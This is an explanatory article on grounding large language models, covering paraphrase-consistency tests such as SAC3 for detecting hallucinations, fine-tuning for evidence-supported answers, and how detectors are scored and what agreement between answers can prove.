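# Grounding in large language models: paraphrase-consistency tests for hallucination and fine-tuning for evidence-supported answers

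## What grounding means, and where the two methods act

Grounding a large language model means tying its answers to evidence that someone can check. A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a program that is trained on a very large body of text and writes text in reply to text. Its writing is equally fluent whether the content is right or wrong. Researchers call a fluent statement by a model a hallucination if it is false or if the evidence given to the model does not support it.

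A paraphrase-consistency test catches some hallucinations after the model has answered, by putting the same question to it in several wordings and treating disagreement among the answers as a warning. Fine-tuning for evidence-supported answers happens before anyone uses the model. Developers train it further on examples in which every claim in the answer follows from documents in the input, so that it learns to cite those documents and to decline when they do not contain the answer. The two methods fail in different cases because only the fine-tuned model depends on documents.

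### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) treat a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. They point out that a model that gives every string a positive probability, as models commonly do, will sometimes produce a falsehood.

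Suppose a model is asked which American television network first aired the sitcom *Seinfeld*. It gives the right answer, NBC, a probability of 0.6 and ABC 0.3, with the rest spread over other networks. Someone who asks ten times should expect NBC about six times and ABC about three. Lowering a setting called temperature concentrates the draws on the most likely token, so the model repeats that answer more often, whether or not it is true. If ABC had the 0.6 probability instead, the model would answer ABC nearly every time at a very low temperature.

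Rewording a question can also change the answer, because different input text produces different token probabilities before sampling begins. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, measured the effects of both rewording and sampling on questions such as what happens to a person who eats watermelon seeds. They collected answers to four rewordings of each question, and separately collected answers to the unchanged question at different temperatures. All eight models were less consistent across rewordings than across temperatures. For one version of GPT-3, the agreement score was 53.9 across rewordings and 82.1 across temperatures. Some of that gap may arise because automatic paraphrases can change a question's meaning.

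### Factuality and faithfulness

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with checkable facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user supplied or from the rest of the answer. In one of its examples of unfaithfulness, the input places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in "mountain ranges". Faithfulness hallucinations also include ignored instructions and faulty reasoning steps. Grounding involves a narrower distinction between factuality, which is an answer's agreement with the world, and faithfulness, which is its agreement with the evidence the model was given, whether or not that evidence is true.

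An answer can be faithful to its source or true without being both. If a model is given a document with the false statement that ABC first aired *Seinfeld*, the answer "ABC" is faithful but false. If the document is instead a page about the show's cast that mentions no network, the answer "NBC" is true but unsupported, and a reader who follows a citation to that page won't find any evidence for it.

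Under some definitions, a true answer can count as a hallucination. Huang and colleagues recount that older research on automatic summaries used the term "extrinsic hallucination" for any output that the source could not verify. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further. They use "procedural hallucination" for cases where a model's statements are all true but come from flawed reasoning or have no proper basis in its training data, because they consider such correctness a coincidence. Their argument concerns training data, but it also applies to documents in the input, since a reader with only the cast page cannot tell whether an unsupported statement is true.

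### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In pretraining, the model's probabilities come to fit a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors, on a sample that is half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can do the sorting: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that a model which sorts badly must also write errors:

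err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_IIV is the share of statements it sorts wrongly (IIV stands for "is it valid"). |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their real share of the training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So when facts follow no pattern, the model sorts statements badly and makes errors, even if the training text contains no mistakes. In an idealised setting, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

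This bound applies to pretrained models and does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers from a fixed table and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Such a reply is an abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence or the model's knowledge is insufficient.

Later training could teach models to abstain much more often than they do. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even guessing a birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

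OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, reports two models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a mistake in the question itself. The instruction is to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, because it loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If its chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 a mistake loses one point, so the SimpleQA figures would give gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 points per hundred questions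 and o4-mini −51. These scores are only illustrative, because neither model took the test under that rule.

The pretraining half of the explanation has stronger support than the grading half. It is a theorem, with the usual caution about idealised assumptions, whereas the grading half rests on an argument about incentives and a count of benchmarks. The 2025 paper reports no training run in which new grading produced a more careful model. A follow-up adds some evidence on why developers might pass over a remedy that works. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice each. Each model then judged whether its own two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones,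 so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would count the change as a loss.

This procedure is a simple self-check that asks the model the identical question more than once. A paraphrase test that leads to abstention has the same tradeoff, because it will also discard some correct answers.

### Where the idea of consistency under rewording comes from

The three birthdays show why disagreement between answers can be a warning sign. The study of disagreement under rewording goes back to Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), who wanted to know whether a model could stand in for a database of facts. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, they wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "*Seinfeld* premiered on ___" and "*Seinfeld* originally aired on ___", and had models fill the blank from a list of candidates. Their consistency score is the share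 of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. If three wordings get the answers NBC, NBC and ABC, one of the three pairs agrees, so the score is one third. The most consistent model, BERT-large, scored 61.1%. The models were small by present standards and filled blanks rather than answering questions, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems.

Elazar and colleagues' definition of consistency has lasted, and they deliberately kept it separate from correctness. BERT-large, for example, was consistent but wrong when it named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings they print. A trivial program that always gives the most common answer for a relation scored 100% on consistency and 23.1% on accuracy. The researchers also trained a model to give the same answer across different wordings of the same fact. Combined with ordinary word-prediction training, this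 raised consistency from 58.2% to 64.0% and slightly improved accuracy. Without the ordinary training, consistency rose to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

Still, accuracy and consistency tended to rise together in their data, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.82 depending on the model. A detector needs some correlation of this kind to work. Raj and colleagues, who scored longer, free-form answers, reported no apparent correlation between accuracy and consistency.

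### One question, two points of intervention

In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort remedies for hallucination by when they act. Detection finds a hallucination after it has occurred, while prevention changes the data or the training beforehand. The paraphrase test is a detection method, and the fine-tuning is a prevention method.

Suppose a user asks which network first aired *Seinfeld* and the model answers "ABC". A paraphrase test rewords the question ("On which channel did *Seinfeld* premiere?", "What network originally broadcast *Seinfeld*?"), a step that the published procedure SAC3 automates, and sends the new versions to the model. If the model answers "NBC" to both, the test flags the original answer because the answers disagree, and the product can show a warning or abstain. The test doesn't look up the correct answer or use any document, so "ABC" passes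 if the model gives it for every wording. It is then a stubborn error, a wrong answer that the model repeats however the question is sampled or worded.

A consistency test has to compare the meaning of answers, because "NBC" and "the National Broadcasting Company" agree without sharing a word. Raj and colleagues give the pair "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite", which a word-by-word comparison would score as inconsistent. One of their solutions is an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

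Fine-tuning happens before the model is put into use. Developers train it on questions with documents attached, using example responses that cite a passage when the documents support an answer and abstain when they don't. In use, the model usually gets its documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches documents for the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. If the search finds a page that names NBC, the model should answer "NBC" and cite the page. If the search finds only the cast page, the model should decline to answer. If it finds the page with the false claim about ABC, a model that has learned this behavior perfectly will answer "ABC" and cite that page.

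RAG supplies evidence but does not produce this behaviour by itself. The model also has to be trained to stay within that evidence. Kalai and colleagues observe that their argument about grading also applies to models with search, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search does not find a confident answer.

Work on evidence-supported answers also uses entailment models, to judge whether a cited passage supports a claim. Both settings may use the same classifier, but it measures consistency when it compares two answers and faithfulness when it compares an answer with a document. In either case, checking factuality also requires comparing the answer with something known to be true.

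### How researchers score a detector

Researchers test a detector on answers that people have already marked right or wrong. A paraphrase test gives each answer a risk score, for instance the share of answer pairs that disagree. Researchers usually summarize the detector's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it scores a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

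Suppose a detector ranks five answers like this, riskiest first:

| Risk score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | wrong |
| 0.7 | right |
| 0.4 | wrong |
| 0.2 | right |
| 0.1 | right |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 outranks all three right answers, and the one at 0.4 outranks two of them. That makes five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC measures only the ranking, so someone still has to decide how high a score should trigger a warning.

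Now suppose the second wrong answer is a stubborn error, so the model gives the same wrong reply to every wording of the question. Its risk score drops from 0.4 to 0, below the scores of all three right answers. Only three of the six pairs of wrong and right answers are then in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

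## How a paraphrase-consistency test works: the SAC3 procedure and its trial

Some wrong answers pass a self-check but change when the question is reworded. To catch them, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), from the software company Intuit and Vanderbilt University, built a paraphrase-consistency test out of ordinary prompts in *SAC3* (semantic-aware cross-check consistency). They designed it for black-box models such as ChatGPT, which users can reach only by sending text and reading the reply. Detectors that need token probabilities could not work on ChatGPT because it did not provide them.

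The SAC3 researchers had seen self-checks miss wrong answers and flag correct ones. ChatGPT repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to "Is pi smaller than 3.2?", so a self-check would have passed it. On a question about US senators, its original answer, at temperature zero, was correct, but several samples at a higher temperature were wrong, so a self-check would have flagged the correct answer.

### From one question to a risk score

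The procedure starts once the model has answered a question.

1. Ask a language model for *k* questions that mean the same as the original.
2. Show the model each new question beside the original, ask whether the two are equivalent, and discard any that it rejects.
3. Put the remaining questions to the model under test and collect its answers.
4. Compare each new question and its answer, taken together, with the original question and its answer. Record 0 if the two pairs mean the same and 1 if they don't.
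5. Average these numbers to get a risk score.
6. Flag the original answer if the score passes a threshold, such as 0.5.

As a formula, the question-level score is

Z_Q = (1 / (k × n)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ C(P₀, Pᵢⱼ)

P₀ is the original question with its answer, and Pᵢⱼ is rewording *i* with its *j*-th answer. C is the 0 or 1 from step 4, and *n* is the number of answers per rewording. Zhang and colleagues set *n* to 1 in their trial, so the score is the share of rewordings whose answers conflict with the original. Their self-check score is the same average over repeated answers to the unchanged question.

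Step 2 matters because a reworded question can have a different right answer. If a rewording of "Which network first aired *Seinfeld*?" drops the word "first", a channel that shows reruns becomes a correct answer, and the test counts the conflict against the true answer, "NBC". A lax filter causes such false alarms, while one that is too strict leaves only near-copies of the original question, which makes the test little more than a self-check. Zhang and colleagues used a GPT model both to write the rewordings and to check them, and they do not report how often the check was right. They leave the accuracy of equivalence checks in harder settings, such as dialogue, to further research.

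Step 4 compares question-answer pairs rather than answers alone because rewording a question can reverse what "yes" and "no" mean. For example, "no" to "Is 3691 a prime number?" agrees with "yes" to "Are there any factors of 3691 other than 1 and itself?" A program that compared only the answers would record a conflict there, and it would miss the contradiction in answering "no" to both questions.

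The question about factors comes from a list of five rewordings on Zhang, Li and colleagues' code page for *SAC3* (2023), so inverted questions do occur in practice. The example on that page doesn't quite follow the published design, because its comparison function receives the original question and the new answers but not the rewordings. It therefore can't match each new answer to the question that prompted it. Replies in full sentences, such as "No, 3691 is not a prime number", mostly hide this problem, but the function would probably count a bare "yes" to the question about factors as a conflict even though the answers agree. The code behind the trial may have worked differently.

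### The example of 3691

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the test with the number 3691, which is prime. The model's original answer is that 3691 is not prime because it is divisible by 7 and 13.

| Question | Answer | Conflict (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Is 3691 a prime number? | No, 7 and 13 divide it | 0 |
| Is 3691 a prime number? | No, 7 and 13 divide it | 0 |
| Is 3691 a prime number? | No, 7 and 19 divide it | 0 |
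| Is the number 3691 prime? | Yes | 1 |
| Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one? | Yes | 1 |
| Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691? | Yes | 1 |

The self-check score is (0 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0, so the false answer passes. The paraphrase score is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, the highest possible risk. The third repeated answer gives a different factor, 19 instead of 13, but Zhang and colleagues still count it as agreement because the conclusion about the number is the same.

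In a real run on the code page, by contrast, the self-check gives the stronger warning. GPT-3.5 answers the same question five times and five rewordings once each. Four of the five repeated answers call the number prime, so the self-check score is 0.8. The paraphrase score is only 0.6, because the comparison step counts two of the five answers as agreeing with the original false answer. One of them does falsely deny that 3691 is prime. The other is a non-answer, in which GPT-3.5 says it cannot factorise numbers by hand and adds that 3691 would not be prime if it had other factors. Both scores are above 0.5, so both tests flag the error.

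### The trial of 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with ten rewordings per question. The self-check also used ten answers, sampled at temperature 1. Two of the four question sets contain yes-or-no questions, one about whether a number is prime and the other about whether any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college. The other two contain open-ended questions: HotpotQA's require combining several facts, and NQ-open's are ones that people typed into Google. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

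| Question set | Questions | Self-check | Paraphrase test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 500 | 65.9 | 99.4 |
| Senators | 500 | 56.1 | 99.7 |
| HotpotQA | 250 | 74.2 | 81.3 |
| NQ-open | 250 | 70.5 | 77.2 |

These figures are historical, since every model in the trial dates from 2023 or earlier. Even then, the yes/no errors depended heavily on the prompt. The questions come from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), who found that ChatGPT's first token was "yes" or "no" 98% of the time, before any reasoning. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the senator errors disappeared and the error rate on primes fell to 10% or less. A model that reasons before it answers may therefore make few of the mistakes on which SAC3 scored best.

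### What the yes/no questions can show

The near-perfect scores on primes and senators are weak evidence because the right answer never varies within a set. Every number in the prime set is prime, and no senator fits the description in any of the senator questions. Zhang, Press and colleagues chose this design to study how a model defends a mistake. A model that wrongly denies that a number is prime tends to offer a false factorisation, which they could check.

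The fixed answers allow a shortcut in a trial of a detector. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the wrong answers themselves, using "No, it is not a prime number" for every prime. A rule that flags every "no" about primes and every "yes" about senators would score a perfect 100 without consulting a model.

SAC3 doesn't follow that rule, but it can benefit from the same regularity. Suppose GPT-3.5 always replied "yes, it is prime" to the reworded questions, whatever the number. Every wrong answer would conflict with those replies and every right answer would agree with them, so the AUROC would be 100. GPT-3.5 would also give that reply for 3713, which is 47 × 79, but the trial would not detect this error because the set has no composite numbers.

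The senator questions have a similar weakness, as one of the printed examples shows. The original answer claims that Quentin Burdick, a senator from North Dakota, attended MIT. When asked two reworded versions of the question, GPT-3.5 replied that it had no access to current information and knew of no such senator. The test correctly counted both replies as conflicts. But if a real senator had fitted the description, the same cautious reply would have led the test to flag a true answer.

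Zhang and colleagues defend the ready-made answers because GPT-3.5's own responses to these questions were also mostly a plain yes or no, and because a good detector should judge a statement wherever it came from. Both points are fair, but neither deals with the fixed right answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, show how far ready-made answers can mislead in other trials. On HaluEval, a popular test set for detectors, a simple comparison of the wording of the right and wrong answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to a model's internal workings. They did not test SAC3, so their result is only a reason to be suspicious of its yes/no scores.

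The yes/no sets do show that wording had a large effect on GPT-3.5. In a further run, Zhang and colleagues used only wrong answers and flagged any with a score above 0.5. The self-check caught 48.2% of the false answers about primes and 29.6% of those about senators, while the paraphrase test caught 93.2% and 97.0%. The self-check's low score on senators means that for most of those questions, at least half of the repeated answers agreed with the false claim. Because the run included no right answers, it could not measure false alarms, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

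Zhang and colleagues also give the 97.0% figure in the paper's introduction, where they call it an AUROC. It matches the share of senator errors caught in the run with only wrong answers, whereas the AUROC for senators was 99.7. The mislabelling understates the result and confuses the share of errors caught with AUROC, which also penalises false alarms.

The senator result did not hold for other models. The paraphrase test caught 61.6% of the false senator answers with GPT-4 and 66.3% with Google's PaLM 2. For more than a third of the questions, GPT-4's answers did not contradict the false claim often enough to trigger a warning, even across ten wordings. The self-check caught only 18.4% with GPT-4 and 19.2% with PaLM 2. On the prime number questions, the paraphrase test still caught more than 90% of the false answers with both models.

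### The open-ended questions

HotpotQA and NQ-open offer better evidence. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers itself, the right answers vary, and the researchers marked each one by hand. The gain over the self-check was 7.1 points on HotpotQA and 6.7 on NQ-open, a long way below the 33 and 44 points on the yes/no sets. Gains with GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were of the same order, from 4.8 to 7.5 points. (Zhang and colleagues label these figures as accuracy, but the GPT-3.5 figures beside them are identical to its AUROCs, so the others are probably AUROCs too.)

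With 250 questions per set, a gain of seven points is uncertain. If half the answers were wrong, each AUROC has a margin of error of about five points either way, by a standard approximation. Because the gains were in the same direction on two sets and three models, some real advantage is likely, though it could be well below seven points. Another reason for doubt is that, according to the code page, the released code reached an AUROC of only 67 to 68 on 100 of the HotpotQA items, compared with 81.3 in the published trial. The smaller sample may account for part of the gap.

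Temperature may also have contributed to the gain. The self-check sampled at temperature 1, whereas the example on the code page uses temperature 0 to answer the rewordings. If the trial did the same, its two methods differed in randomness as well as wording, so the gain cannot be attributed to wording alone. Results for rewording are less favourable in later trials that hold more of these conditions equal.

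### Adding a second model

Different models often make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues added an optional check by a verifier, a second model that answers the same questions. The full score is

Z_all = Z_Q + λ × (Z_M + Z_QM)

Z_M is the share of the verifier's answers to the original question that conflict with the original answer, and Z_QM is the same share for the rewordings. The weight λ reflects how much the user trusts the verifier. In the example of 3691, the verifier answers "prime" every time, so all three terms are 1. The total is 3 with the default λ of 1, and 2 with a λ of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting λ above 1 for a verifier that specialises in the subject and below 1 for a small general one.

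Zhang and colleagues used two open models as verifiers, Falcon-7b and Guanaco-33b, with mixed results. With Guanaco, the AUROC rose from 81.3 to 87.0 on HotpotQA but stayed at 77.2 on NQ-open. In the run with only wrong answers, detection rose from 93.2% to 99.4% on primes and fell from 97.0% to 85.6% on senators. The researchers explain that both verifiers declined to answer many senator questions for lack of information.

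That fall also shows that the description is incomplete. No term in the formula can be negative, so adding the verifier cannot lower an answer's score or, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, make the test catch fewer errors. The researchers probably rescaled the total before applying the threshold. Anyone who implements the formula as printed would need to choose a new threshold.

Later work gives stronger evidence for using a second model. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested 20 pairings of a target model with a verifier on three sets of factual questions, without rewording the questions. They first trained a neural network to extract as much information as possible from the agreement among a model's own repeated answers, and found that the best existing self-checks did nearly as well. A verifier added information that repetition could not supply. With Llama-3-70B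 as the verifier, the AUROC rose by 7 to 10 points on average. Even a verifier weaker than the target could help if its answers carried moderate weight.

To save money, Xue and colleagues call the verifier only when the self-check score falls in an uncertain middle range. This kept 95% of the gain while cutting verifier calls by 13.5% to 28%. But if a model repeats a wrong answer consistently, which is the kind of error SAC3 was designed to catch, its self-check score is low, and the procedure accepts the answer without calling the verifier.

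### What the test costs

Zhang and colleagues mainly count the calls that produce answers. If the number of samples and the number of rewordings are both *n*, a self-check needs *n* of these calls, while the full version of SAC3 needs *n* to the target model and 2*n* to the verifier. The prompts that write and filter the rewordings and compare the answers require additional calls.

Without a verifier, testing ten rewordings takes 31 model calls if the filter keeps them all: one to write the rewordings, ten to filter them, ten to answer them and ten to compare the answers. A self-check that draws ten samples and compares them the same way takes 20 calls. A verifier that answers the original question and all ten rewordings adds 11 answers and 11 comparisons, bringing the total to 53. Many of these calls can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows more slowly than the cost.

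Most users would not need ten rewordings. Zhang and colleagues tested two to ten and found that the gains shrank after about five. They recommend two to four in practice. Three rewordings take ten calls, counted the same way. The curve on the code page is even flatter. AUROC was almost the same with three samples as with 15, while the time per question rose from 2.2 to 5.5 seconds.

The comparisons can also be made with fewer model calls. In *SCE*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) put all the answers into one prompt and asked GPT-3.5 to compare them in a single call. On 1,908 sentences from machine-written biographies, this identified false statements about as well as separate comparisons did.

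SAC3 can be slow even with few samples. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) compared it with a prompt-based self-check on two newer open models, using five samples per question for SAC3 and 20 for the self-check. On NQ-open, SAC3 took 15.5 seconds per question with LLaMA 3.1 and 29.4 with Qwen 2.5, while the self-check took 13.4 and 12.2. SAC3 was also worse at ranking wrong answers in five of six comparisons, though it used a quarter of the samples.

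## Theory: what agreement between answers can and cannot prove

*Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) shows that, in a simplified case where rewording disturbs the model in a particular way, the share of rewordings that produce an answer equals the probability the model assigns to that answer. This is useful when the model's provider doesn't disclose that probability. But a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

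### Why agreement recovers confidence

Yang and colleagues start with a model that always picks its most probable answer, so all variation comes from the rewording. Suppose there are only two possible answers to the *Seinfeld* question, ABC and NBC. By the last step of its computation, the model has turned the question into a long list of numbers, *z*. The choice between the two answers depends on a single score, w·z + b, in which training has fixed w and b. The model answers ABC if the score is positive and NBC if it is negative, and the probability that it gives to ABC is

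p(ABC) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

A score of 0.85, for example, corresponds to a probability of 70%.

Rewording the question changes *z*, so the score moves. Yang and colleagues write the new *z* as an average, z_mean, plus noise, ε. They assume that w·ε, the movement of the score, follows a logistic distribution with mean 0 and scale 1. This is a bell-shaped curve, and the chance that a draw from it exceeds −s is exactly 1/(1 + e^−s). A reworded question gets the answer ABC whenever w·ε is greater than −(w·z_mean + b), so

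share of rewordings answered ABC = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z_mean + b)) = p(ABC)

The general form, given in their Proposition 3.1, is p_A(x) = p(A | z_mean, f), where x is the question, f is the model and A is the most common answer across rewordings.

The derivation works equally well for ABC, which is false, and for NBC, because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. If the model gives ABC a probability of 99.9%, it will repeat the error almost every time.

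An agreement rate of 70% means a 70% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Ordinary pretraining tends to improve calibration, but Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that later training on human feedback made GPT-4's calibration worse. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), scores from detectors that measure a model's uncertainty clearly separated answers that stayed the same under different prompts from answers that changed. The statistical evidence that these scores separated right answers from wrong ones was much weaker.

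### How much depends on the assumptions

The share of rewordings that get the same answer depends on the scale of the noise. With a score of 0.85, the model's probability for ABC is 70%. If the noise has a scale of 0.5 instead of 1, about 85% of rewordings get the answer ABC, and if the scale is 2, about 60% do. Gentle rewordings therefore overstate the model's confidence, and drastic ones understate it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scale of the noise is generally unknown. In their experiments, they adjusted how freely a model wrote the rewordings until accuracy and calibration were in reasonable balance. This adjustment requires questions with known answers.

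A mean of 0 requires that rewordings favour neither answer on average, a condition that is easy to violate. One test question asks what part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. Mistral-7B, a small open model, expanded it into a question about the organ that begins these changes "through enzyme secretion". The right option is saliva, but two of the wrong options contain the word "enzymes", so the added phrase may well steer a model towards them.

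Yang and colleagues prove the result only for two possible answers. They expect it to hold approximately with more options if two are much more probable than the rest. They also compared the logistic curve with the actual movements of the score. The two match closely in the plot they show, which covers Mistral-7B on one test with one style of rewording.

The probability in the proposition belongs to z_mean, an average over rewordings, but a test like SAC3 judges the answer to the user's own wording. If that wording is unusual, the model's confidence in its original answer could be quite different.

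### What happened in the experiments

Yang and colleagues tested four ways of rewording a question, from swapping in synonyms to adding context, on three open models and three multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA). The model under test usually wrote the ten rewordings itself, without seeing the answer options. They took the most common answer across the rewordings as the final answer and used its share of the answers as the confidence.

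They compared this with two alternatives. The first, a naive baseline, assigns 100% confidence to the model's single answer. The second uses the probabilities the model computes for the answer options from its logits, the raw scores in its last layer. The table shows the results on ARC-Challenge, using the rewording style with the best Brier score for each model. The Brier score measures the squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better.

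| Model | Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Always 100% | 0.742 | 0.5 | 0.517 |
| Mistral-7B | Logits | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.503 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewordings | 0.602 | 0.847 | 0.509 |
| Llama-2-7B | Always 100% | 0.483 | 0.5 | 1.034 |
| Llama-2-7B | Logits | 0.483 | 0.621 | 0.853 |
| Llama-2-7B | Rewordings | 0.373 | 0.687 | 0.778 |
| Llama-2-13B | Always 100% | 0.508 | 0.5 | 0.983 |
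| Llama-2-13B | Logits | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0.704 |
| Llama-2-13B | Rewordings | 0.445 | 0.721 | 0.714 |

The naive baseline gives every answer the same confidence, so it can't rank them and its AUROC is always 0.5. Yang and colleagues' headline gains of 10 to 40 points in AUROC are measured against this baseline, which almost any signal would beat.

The comparison with logits is more informative. If the proposition held exactly, rewordings would recover the model's own probabilities and the two AUROCs would be about equal, but rewordings had the higher AUROC for all three models on all three tests. A likely reason is that the two methods were ranking different answers. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, taking the most common answer across rewordings increased the number of wrong answers from about 26 to 40 per hundred. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of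 the question. A garbled question tends to produce scattered answers, and a wrong answer with little agreement is easy to rank as risky. Some of the method's AUROC may therefore come from detecting errors that the method introduced.

Yang and colleagues recommend the Brier score because it accounts for the lost accuracy. Logits did better on that measure in seven of the nine comparisons, though often narrowly. A product can avoid that loss by keeping the original answer and using the rewordings only to decide whether to flag it, as SAC3 does.

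In ordinary use, models also sample at random, which adds noise of its own. Yang and colleagues extend their formula to this case:

p_A ≈ 0.5 + (p − 0.5) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here *p* is the model's probability for its favoured answer, s₁ is the scale of the sampling noise and s₂ is the scale of the rewording noise. If *p* is 0.9 and the only noise is sampling noise with a scale of 1, the expected agreement is 90%. Adding rewording noise of the same scale lowers it to about 78%. This helps if the model was overconfident and hurts otherwise. With sampling switched on, every style of rewording raised AUROC on all three tests for Mistral-7B and lowered it on all three for Llama-2-13B. Yang and colleagues therefore advise users to check whether rewording suits their own model and task.

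They also let each model reason step by step before it answered. On every test, this gave a better Brier score than rewording for Mistral-7B, the most accurate of the three models, and a worse one for the two Llama models. These are small models from 2023, so the figures are poor evidence about current systems.

### What a flag is worth

A detector with a known AUROC can be useful in one product and a nuisance in another, because the value of a flag depends on how often the model is wrong. The example below uses 1,000 answers and invented rates. The test flags any answer that varies under rewording, which includes 10% of right answers in every column.

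| | 20% wrong, 60% of errors vary | 5% wrong, 60% of errors vary | 5% wrong, 30% of errors vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 120 | 30 | 15 |
| Right answers flagged | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 24% | 14% |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 80 | 20 | 35 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 10% | 2.3% | 3.9% |

When 20% of answers are wrong, most of the test's flags are correct, and the error rate among the answers that pass is half the overall rate. If the model improves until only 5% of its answers are wrong and the test performs exactly as before, with an AUROC of 0.75, three out of four flags are false alarms.

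The last column adds the assumption that a better model's remaining errors are more consistent, so only 30% of them vary. About 14% of flags are correct, and about 4% of the unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 5% before any testing. A product that abstained on every flag would discard 95 right answers to avoid 15 wrong ones. Under a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer and none for an abstention, abstaining improves the score only if the penalty for a mistake is more than about six points. In the first column, the penalty only has to be more than two thirds of a point.

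The general formula for the share of correct flags is

π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × a)

where π is the share of answers that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong answers that the test flags and *a* is the share of right answers that it flags. Of these, only *a* can be bounded without collecting wrong answers.

### A guarantee about false alarms

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, show how to bound *a*. Their method starts with a calibration set, a collection of questions that the model is known to answer correctly. Each question gets a risk score, such as the amount of disagreement among 20 sampled answers. A new question gets a score in the same way, and its conformal p-value is

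q = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration questions)

If 19 of 999 calibration questions score at least as high as the new question, q is 20/1,000, or 0.02, so this much disagreement is rare when the model is right. A rule that flags every question with a q of 0.1 or less will flag about 10% of correctly answered questions, because a new question that the model answers correctly is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking.

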